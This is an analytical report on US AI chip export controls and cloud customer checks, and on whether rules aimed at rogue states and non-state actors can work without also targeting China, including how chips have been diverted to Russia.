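# Can AI Chip Controls Target Third States and Non-State Actors Without Targeting China?

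## What are AI chip controls and cloud customer checks, and whom are they meant to stop?

The United States requires a government licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several dozen other countries. These chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models (adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well) and run the finished models for customers. The controls date from October 2022, and their main purpose has been to slow China. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

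Others have proposed using the same tools to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, criminals and hostile smaller states. The US government adopted part of this aim in a May 2026 statement about keeping AI models from non-state actors, meaning private groups that act without a government's authority. A companion measure to chip controls, the cloud customer check, would require companies that rent out chips to verify who is renting them. Whether a government can keep dangerous AI from these groups and states without also acting against China depends a good deal on how the controls and checks work.

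### Why chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set computing power apart from the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip. And it is quantifiable, because engineers can count the operations a chip performs. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can easily copy. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall it.

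Very few firms can produce the chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, factories in Taiwan make them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print their finest features. Governments therefore have a small number of points at which to intervene, but these are spread across several countries. CSIS's survey lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints. After the first controls, one US official conceded that they would lose effectiveness unless other countries joined.

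The computing used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a developer at the frontier has to buy or rent chips in bulk, and bulk purchases are hard to hide. A government has much less control over someone who only wants to use an existing model, because that takes few chips, or none if the user opens an account with an AI company.

### How an export licence works

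The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. An exporter first classifies the item. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of BIS's control list, and computers that contain them under entry 4A090. For most goods, the exporter then checks BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, a table with a row for each country and columns for reasons such as nuclear nonproliferation, regional stability and anti-terrorism. An "X" in the relevant box means that the shipment needs a licence, according to BIS's guide for exporters. For AI chips, the regulations set out the destinations that require a licence in a separate paragraph. Some recipients and uses require a licence whatever the country, and BIS warns that this can apply even to low-technology consumer goods.

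Under provisions that CustomsMobile reproduces, an applicant for an AI chip licence submits a purchase order and the combined computing power of the goods, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. In January 2026 BIS published conditions for certain chip exports to China, one of which caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. How officials usually decide applications can therefore matter as much as the wording of the rule.

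US law also applies to goods abroad. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export and may need its own licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to items that foreign factories make with US technology or software, so the rule can cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States.

### How much chip is too much

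Somebody has to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same across formats. For example, the H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second, but on numbers with half the bit length.

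BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The first version of the controls had covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but had slower links, and sold it lawfully in China. BIS revised the controls after concluding that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, which startled investors in January 2025.

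TPP can also be added up across chips. In November 2026, BIS adopted a threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, for data centres that serve certain foreign customers.

### Destination, end user and end use

Imagine 800 H100s on their way from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Nairobi.

A destination control requires a licence because of the country the goods are going to. It does not cover the shipment to Nairobi, whoever owns the building, because AI chips need a licence to go to Iran but not to Kenya. If the buyer later sends the chips on to Iran, that re-export breaks US law, but by then the chips have already left. Moving controlled goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one is called diversion.

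An end-user control requires a licence because of who will receive or use the goods. If the Nairobi data centre belongs to a company with its headquarters in Beijing, the shipment needs a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that since November 2023 the requirement has covered companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever they operate. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of named companies, institutions and people. Neither measure helps if the owner hides behind a front company or belongs to a group that officials have not yet identified.

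An end-use control requires a licence because of what the goods will be used for. Suppose the Nairobi owners are Kenyans with no foreign parent, and they plan to run simulations for a foreign missile programme. The exporter needs a licence if it knows about this plan or has grounds to suspect it. The control therefore misses buyers who hide their plans well, or who change them later without telling anyone. For decades US end-use rules dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an end-use control on items intended for a supercomputer in China.

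Drafters mix the three kinds. BIS wrote its November 2026 rule on rented computing as an end-use control, but whether the rule applies depends on where the data centre's customers are headquartered.

### Country Group D:5

The chip rules refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, BIS's group of arms-embargoed countries. In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* listed 22 members: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The chip rules name Macau separately because it is not in the group.

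The State Department, not BIS, determines which countries are in D:5 by deciding which ones may not buy American arms. *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, by Duffy, Slack and Schroll, explains that a change to the State Department's list takes effect in D:5 at once, even before BIS amends its table. The State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS amended its table in February 2026 with *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). The embargo on Ethiopia ended in May 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *State Department Terminates ITAR Arms Embargo on Ethiopia* (2026). The two lists do not match perfectly. Cyprus appears in the table in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) but not in BIS's, and BIS's footnote gives the State Department's list priority where they differ.

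So the chip rules use a list made for arms sales. China has been under a US arms embargo since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and D:5 also includes countries with almost no AI industry, such as Eritrea and Haiti. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), AI chips need a licence for countries in D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. BIS maintains those two groups for national security and missile reasons. Chips also need a licence for five more countries where BIS fears diversion.

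### Rented chips, customer checks and supplier regimes

Remote access means using chips over a network by renting them in someone else's data centre. A developer in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Johor, Malaysia, without any chips entering China. Controls on the physical shipment of chips do not cover this unless they also set conditions on what the data centre does afterwards. BIS (2026) gave this gap as the reason for its November rule.

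A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a seller to find out who its customers are, as banks already do for account holders. A cloud provider would verify a customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose. A 2023 executive order imposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Narrower KYC requirements remain, including in the January 2026 conditions for chip exports to China, which require the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. Ansari considers the check simple enough for any one provider, but a customer whom one company turns away can split its work among several others.

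A supplier regime is a group of exporting states that agree on what they will not sell and to whom. Four exist for sensitive goods: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members draw up common lists by unanimous agreement and apply them through national law. This process is slow, and according to CSIS's survey, adding an item to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Wassenaar's founding document also includes a commitment that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state", which would be hard to reconcile with US chip policy towards China. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but only Russia belongs to Wassenaar.

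### Whom the controls might aim at

The United States built the present system to target China, a rival great power. In the October 2022 rule, BIS cited China's defence modernisation and military-civil fusion, its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Raimondo's remark shows a broader worry about losing a technological lead. An opponent of this kind has money, engineers and its own chip factories, and needs very large amounts of computing power.

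Third states, meaning every country except the United States and China, raise three concerns. Iran, North Korea and Russia might use AI for weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Other governments mean no harm but cannot police their territory. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in a US-China expert dialogue on AI, observes that many developing countries lack the capacity to enforce rules, so even small malicious groups could cause disproportionate disruption there. Some third states concern Washington only because chips reach China through them, and controls on those states are aimed at China even if they formally apply to another country.

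The fear about non-state actors is that they could cause sudden, concentrated harm. Chan's essay for the same dialogue, *AI risks from non-state actors*, describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents probing a bank or power company for weaknesses at once, and AI tools that guide untrained people through making a biological weapon. Chan adds that access to frontier models costs a user several hundred dollars. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, doubts that arms control can easily cope, since laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint of a nuclear programme. Ansari's point that computing is detectable applies to a different activity, training a frontier model, which leaves a large footprint, whereas asking a finished model for help leaves almost none.

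The categories also overlap in practice. Qi points out that models, cloud services and skilled people move between state and non-state actors, and a cloud company in a weak state might serve both a Chinese laboratory and a criminal gang from the same building.

### Three tests of separability

Saying that a control on rogue actors is "separate" from the campaign against China can mean three different things.

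A control is separable in law if someone can write it without China as a target. This is the easiest test. BIS already keeps a list, Country Group E:1, of the countries it classes as supporters of terrorism, which are Iran, North Korea and Syria. To leave China out of a chip rule, a drafter could replace Country Group D:5 with E:1.

A control is separable in effect if it still works when written without targeting China. The E:1 rule might not, because a trader in Shenzhen could buy H100s freely and resell them in Tehran, or a Chinese cloud company could rent them to an Iranian customer. Closing those routes would mean checking Chinese buyers, unless Beijing did the checking itself.

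A control is politically separable if Beijing believes that China is not a target. Neutral wording may not achieve this. A rule requiring KYC for every large cloud customer in the world would name no country, and it might work rather well against front companies. But cloud providers would be collecting ownership records on Chinese AI firms, and an American agency with a declared interest in slowing those firms might be able to ask for the records. Conversely, Beijing might come to tolerate a rule that kept China on its list if BIS routinely approved Chinese applications.

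The tests require different evidence. A reader can settle the legal test by reading the rule. The practical test depends on who buys chips, who resells them and how much computing a dangerous project needs. Beijing's beliefs are the hardest to establish because Chinese officials can gain from claiming to be more suspicious than they are, so their actions when Washington offers a narrower rule are better evidence than their statements about it.

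## Do today's US rules distinguish rogue actors from China?

US rules distinguished rogue actors from China more clearly in 2022 than they do now. When BIS first controlled AI chips, it wrote one licence requirement for China and another for the countries it classes as supporters of terrorism, and gave a separate reason for each. A year later it merged most of its targets into Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list, and Chinese and North Korean companies have faced largely the same chip rules since. BIS's published reasons have changed less than the rules. They are mostly about China, and the main exception is a January 2025 rule that was never enforced.

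### October 2022: the same chips, two reasons

Each entry on BIS's control list carries one or more reasons for control, and each reason applies to its own set of countries. BIS used two reasons for AI chips and the computers that contain them. "Regional stability" applied only to China, and "anti-terrorism" applied to Iran, North Korea and Syria. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send the same chip to China or Iran, but for different reasons. BIS also controlled a class of weaker chips for anti-terrorism reasons only, so the controls on Iran began at a lower level of performance than those on China. BIS did not need a new entry for Russia, because separate sanctions rules had required a licence for practically any advanced chip sold there since its invasion of Ukraine that February.

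BIS explained in detail only why it was restricting China. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. It also noted China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. It gave no similar account of Iran or North Korea, whose licence requirement followed from an existing policy on state sponsors of terrorism, and it did not discuss terrorist or criminal groups.

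In January 2023 BIS extended its China controls to Macau. A later BIS notice gives two reasons: Macau is a Special Administrative Region of China, and chips sent there might go on to the mainland.

### October 2023: more countries, the same purpose

The next rule extended the regional stability requirement from China and Macau to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few close partners on those lists. The additions included Russia, Iran, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for D:5 countries and Macau, meaning that officials would normally refuse them. It applied a presumption of approval to applications for the other countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

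Although the rule added several dozen countries, BIS summarised its purpose as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military. When companies complained that the 2022 controls had given them no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment. A later BIS press release on corrections to the rule again described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

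In 2025 BIS gave a broader account, describing the 2023 additions as "countries of concern not captured by the 2022 controls". That is plausible for Russia and Iran, but less so for Vietnam or the Emirates, where BIS had promised to approve most sales. A licence requirement with a presumption of approval mainly lets officials see who is buying, and the buyers they had said they would refuse were those with parent companies in embargoed countries.

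### January 2025: a rule for almost everyone

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for some, creating three tiers. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. BIS kept the existing strict rules for D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, went into a middle tier, where buyers could import small quantities after the exporter notified BIS, and larger quantities up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027. A data centre operator could get more by accepting security measures and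 becoming a "validated end user".

Under the rule, BIS also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight models.

BIS gave reasons for this rule that go well beyond China. It cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for both state and non-state actors. It described how a model trained on chemical or biological data could be used to guide a non-expert through making a weapon. It argued that controlling large clusters of chips would reduce the risk of "malicious state and non-state actors" obtaining advanced models. In the same document, BIS described China as a diversion problem, because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also wanted to preserve American technological leadership.

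This rule had the best claim of all the chip rules to be about dangerous actors in general, but its measures fit that purpose loosely. BIS placed no new restriction on using advanced models through apps or programming interfaces, so a group that wanted a model's help could open an account or download an open-weight model. The caps could have prevented the training of a frontier model in a middle-tier country, but that is a project for a government or a very large company.

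The wider purpose also caused diplomatic problems. To avoid basing the rule entirely on China and the other embargoed states, BIS had to require licenses for trade with nearly every country, and industry and US allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required.

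### May 2026: Chinese companies outside China

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement for firms with parents in embargoed countries still applied. BIS seems not to have foreseen this problem. The 2023 requirement had been in a separate section, but the Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the worldwide requirement.

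BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not, since it predated the Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, some Chinese AI firms had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* quotes one source who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. BIS let data centre operators acting in good faith keep running the equipment they already had "until further notice".

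The guidance applies equally to a Russian company's branch in Dubai. Its wording therefore has no special rule for China, even though the reported purchases it stopped were Chinese.

### November 2026: rented computing

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS accepts public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Following an executive order on terminology, it uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

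The central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, which covers rented computing, an area BIS had largely not regulated before. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014. BIS has not fully abandoned this position. Section 744.24 attaches a condition to the chips, concerning what the data centre later does with them.

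Suppose a company in Johor orders servers for a new data centre and plans to rent most of them to a developer from Hangzhou. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster points out that the figure covers all "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as one system, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work between two linked buildings.

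If the Johor company signs the Hangzhou customer only after the servers arrive, it must apply for the licence itself, because the rule also covers a change of use. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign machine and make up a small share of its value, which would exempt many other goods. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright.

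The rule depends on where the customer comes from, not where the data centre is, so it applies to a data centre in Norway as much as to one in Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the affected data centres as being in embargoed countries.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because, it said, they do not pose the same threat. The exemption suggests that the drafters had Chinese companies in mind, since several of them run shopping and video apps for hundreds of millions of people abroad, and no company in Iran, Cuba or North Korea does anything similar.

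A second provision, a destination control, now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which according to BIS present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided that BIS receives monthly reports. A Malaysian bank therefore needs a licence for chips that an American cloud company in Malaysia can import without one.

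BIS also said it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it threatened them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, or Entity List designations for the people and firms involved. This is the harshest language about third states in any of the chip rules. It concerns their failure to stop other people's purchases, and BIS did not accuse Malaysia or Brazil of wanting dangerous AI themselves.

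The rule makes two further changes. The first tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make before treating a customer's design as uncontrolled, when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence, because BIS wants to oversee companies that have advanced chips made in third countries. The second formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The worldwide licence requirement is gone, and so is the control on model weights, which was BIS's only licence requirement for AI models themselves. BIS kept the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology.

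#### What the rule is for

From its wording alone, the rule could be about rogue actors. BIS's summary of it refers to "certain foreign actors" and "countries of concern" without mentioning China, and the background section lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers. Johnson connects the rule to growing worry about AI in hacking and bioweapon design.

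Other evidence suggests that the rule is aimed at China. The summary repeatedly pairs D:5 with Macau, which BIS added to the controls because of its ties to the mainland. The threshold is too high to affect a terrorist cell. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), described the rule as the latest step to limit Chinese use of American chips. It appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting chips to China.

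In discussions among American leaders described in the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. So the president saw a decision about a company in Singapore as one about relations with China. BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Stan had never seen such an arrangement before.

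### Taking China off the list

If Washington removed China and Macau from every chip rule and left the rest of the text alone, the rules would still cover some countries, because Country Group D:5 would have 21 members left. It is less clear that they would still serve a purpose. In the table, a provision "survives" if the reason for it would still hold.

| Provision | Stated reason | Does it survive without China? |
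|---|---|---|
| Chip licences for China (2022) | Chinese military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance | No |
| Chip licences for Iran, North Korea and Syria (2022) | Anti-terrorism | Yes |
| Chip licences for Macau (2023) | Macau's status; diversion to China | No |
| Chip licences for the rest of D:5 (2023) | China's military; BIS later cited other "countries of concern" | Yes for Iran, North Korea and Russia; doubtful for countries such as Haiti |
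| Chip licences for D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5 (2023) | The same | Mostly not, though some concern about missiles would remain |
| Headquarters test for buyers abroad (2023, confirmed 2026) | Embargoed-country firms could otherwise buy through foreign branches | In part, for Russian and Iranian firms |
| Worldwide licences and national caps (2025, now rescinded) | Malicious state and non-state actors; diversion to China; US leadership | Yes, in weaker form |
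| Section 744.24 on rented computing (2026) | D:5 and Macau firms could train or run models of military use | On paper; few customers outside China would reach the threshold |
| Chip licences for five more countries (2026) | Risk of diversion | Largely not |
| Stricter checks by chip factories (2026) | Designers from restricted countries using factories elsewhere | Largely not |
| Weapons and terrorism controls in Part 744 (older) | Weapons of mass destruction; designated terrorists | Yes |

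The provisions that survive most intact concern Iran, North Korea and Russia, but the chip rules add little there because all three countries face broad American sanctions under separate regulations. If BIS repealed all the AI chip rules it has written since 2022, an exporter would still need a licence to send an H100 to Moscow or Tehran. The additions that matter are the headquarters test and section 744.24, because they apply to Russian and Iranian companies in other countries. Section 744.24 would still have some targets, since Russian firms such as Sberbank and Yandex train large models, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have written these rules for them.

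The diversion provisions are harder to judge, because BIS could say that it fears diversion through Malaysia to Iran. But if BIS had written them with Russia or Iran in mind, it would probably have chosen different countries. Since 2022 Western officials have complained mostly about electronics reaching Russia through Turkey, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is among the five countries.

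The Diffusion Rule does better on this test than anything BIS has enforced. It was justified partly by the risk of weapons in the hands of non-experts, which does not depend on China, and its licence requirement applied worldwide by default rather than to a list of enemies. But the strict bottom tier would still have included China, and much of the urgency behind the national caps came from Chinese purchasing abroad. Without China, BIS might have settled for reporting requirements.

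### The older rules against weapons and terrorists

The US already has export controls that target dangerous actors without targeting China. Part 744 of the export regulations contains controls based on end use and end user, several of them decades older than the AI chip rules. Some require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. These apply nearly everywhere, with exceptions for certain allies. Others require a licence for exports to people and organisations that the US government has designated as terrorists, wherever they are. Section 744.6 also restricts what Americans themselves may do to support weapons programmes abroad, beyond exporting goods.

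These provisions already cover AI chips. An American exporter who knowingly sells an H100 to a designated terrorist group, or to a laboratory working on nerve agents, needs a licence that BIS would be very unlikely to grant. A Chinese company that makes missiles is covered because of that work, as a Pakistani one would be. Today's rules therefore pass the first of the three tests, separability in law.

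Part 744 also contains provisions that are not neutral in this way, including the Entity List, the 2022 control on supercomputers in China and now section 744.24.

The older provisions have the usual weakness of end-user and end-use controls, since most of them depend on what the seller knows. A destination control is much easier to apply because an exporter always knows the shipping address.

### Washington's case for targeting China

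BIS made that weakness the centre of its case in October 2022. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which goods are for military use, which makes controls that depend on the seller's knowledge less effective. If a Chinese university can pass its computing time to a weapons designer, the exporter learns very little from even an honest declaration by the university. BIS therefore decided to require licences even where the seller could not determine the precise end use.

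BIS supported the argument with specific cases. The 2022 rule tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed had been used in nuclear explosive activities, five in 2019 over advanced supercomputing with military ties, and seven in 2021 over support for the armed forces or weapons programmes. BIS also quoted an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. In the Diffusion Rule, it added that military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of advanced chips, which would leave no safe quantity to sell.

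The case is strongest in explaining why China differs from the other countries on the list. Haiti has no nuclear programme, and North Korea has almost no chip industry. Only China has a large arsenal, a capable AI industry and a stated policy of combining them. An American official who believed this would reasonably conclude that Part 744's older provisions were not enough.

BIS's later conduct is somewhat at odds with the claim that nobody can tell civilian from military use in China. If that claim is right, it is not obvious how BIS can exempt Chinese recommender systems, or how in January 2026 it could offer to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to Chinese buyers on conditions. BIS might reply that it is weighing degrees of risk and that no control is perfect. But then the difficulty of knowing the end use is also a matter of degree, and better inspection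 could in principle reduce it.

BIS made a second argument, which does not depend on misuse. In both the 2023 rule and the Diffusion Rule, it cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. This argument would apply even to a Chinese laboratory that did only medical research, and no inspection could resolve the concern. Raimondo's promise not to let China catch up reflects the same argument.

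Both arguments are reasons for having a second set of rules alongside the older ones. Neither implies that a control on terrorists or Iran must also be a control on China. In October 2022, BIS wrote the requirements separately, with one reason for China and another for Iran, North Korea and Syria, so it could have dropped either and kept the other.

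## Could limits on third states work if China were exempt?

BIS could drop its chip rules for China and keep those for Iran, North Korea and Russia. The remaining rules would depend heavily on how well China policed its own exporters. Trade in other controlled electronics since 2022 gives a fair indication of how well it would do so.

### Dangers and routes

A third state might be limited because it is dangerous itself or because chips can pass through it to somewhere else, and these two reasons lead to different lists of countries.

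| Purpose | Countries |
|---|---|
| Keep chips from hostile governments | Iran, North Korea, Russia |
| Stop chips from reaching China through other countries | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil; possibly India and Vietnam |
| Stop chips from reaching Russia through other countries | China (including Hong Kong), India, Kazakhstan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates |

If China were exempt, the second row, including the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, would mostly lose its purpose. The routes to Russia would matter more, and China, now the main target of the controls, would become the most likely way around them.

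Chips pass through some countries on their way to more than one destination. *Russia finds way to buy sanctioned Nvidia AI chips* (Kryzhnyi, 2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that an Indian company sent 1,111 Dell servers with Nvidia AI processors to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Most of the technology came from Malaysia. A server of that model holds eight chips, so Russia may have received nearly 9,000. If they were H100s, their combined computing power would be almost twelve times the threshold at which BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips begins to apply.

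Kazakhstan could end up on several lists. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that its president met Nvidia's then chief executive in October 2026 and told Vladimir Putin a month later that the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both an American-led AI initiative and a Chinese-led rival, and that Washington has hinted it may have to choose. Kazakhstan would find a US rule about Russia easier to accept than one about China, because it could turn away Sberbank's larger orders and still buy technology from both the United States and China.

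### A ban on three countries, with China exempt

Suppose BIS removed China and Macau from every chip rule but still denied licences for exports to Iran, North Korea and Russia. A distributor in Shenzhen lawfully imports 1,000 H100s. Reselling them to a Russian bank would still break American law, because US export controls apply to the chips even after they reach China. But BIS has no power to search a warehouse in Shenzhen or arrest its owner, and only Chinese officials could stop the chips at the border. If BIS discovered the sale, it could add the distributor to the Entity List, but the distributor's associates could then open another company.

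China's willingness to enforce limits on third states probably varies by country. It voted for United Nations sanctions that forbid sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea. It disputed the legality of the UN sanctions on Iran that European governments moved to restore in 2025. There are no UN sanctions on Russia, which can veto them, and Beijing rejects the Western ones as unilateral. Hong Kong's government has said it will enforce only UN sanctions, according to StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026). Russia is therefore the hardest of the three cases, and China's record on Russia may understate what it would do to enforce limits on North Korea.

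The United States has already tried a limited version of the exemption. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. So BIS had foreseen that a Chinese data centre might rent American chips to a Russian customer. But BIS imposes this safeguard as a licence condition, which it could not do under a full exemption because exporters would not need a licence.

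### What has reached Russia since 2022

Something close to this hypothetical already exists for ordinary electronics. American firms routinely sell less advanced chips to China, while the United States and its allies forbid most sales of the same chips to Russia.

The allies' controls cover 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry particularly needs, including processors, radio parts and machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows this trade using figures from Russia's trading partners, because Russia no longer publishes detailed ones. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia bought about 25–30% of these goods from China. It now buys 75–85% from China, and direct sales from the sanctioning countries have practically stopped.

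Hong Kong matters most for chips. In two categories, processors and other integrated circuits, Hong Kong rather than the mainland replaced the lost Western and allied supply. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Russia is still getting chips from the sanctioning countries through Hong Kong. Other evidence supports this. StateWatch counted 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of sanctioned goods between 2024 and February 2025, and Taiwanese products made up the largest share. According to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*, the New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments from 2022 to 2024 and found that more than 6,000 companies had sent Russia almost $4 billion in restricted chips. Many of the suppliers shared one Hong Kong address.

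China's role has since grown. The Public's *Russia obtains around 90% of its sanctioned technologies from China*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the share of sanctioned technology reaching Russia through China rose from about 80% to over 90% in a year. Part of the rise may reflect the European Union's efforts to close other routes, which would raise China's share even if the volume passing through China stayed the same.

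Beijing does little to hide this trade. China's own customs data show $1.9 billion of these high-priority goods going to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre. Most of these sales broke no Chinese law, so they were not the result of Chinese officials failing to catch smugglers.

Still, the controls have had some effect. The total value of Russia's imports of the 50 types of goods fell by more than half and has not recovered, although the war increased its need for them. In 2025 Russia also paid China roughly four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused this. Russia was already paying a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods, and its premium across all suppliers has been below 50% for most of the war. Using a different measure,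 a Bank of Finland institute found that the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for goods from other countries, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A ban on exporting AI chips to Russia but not to China would therefore probably make the chips scarcer and more expensive in Russia without keeping them out. That might hinder a company that wants to train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, but it would do much less to hinder a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred.

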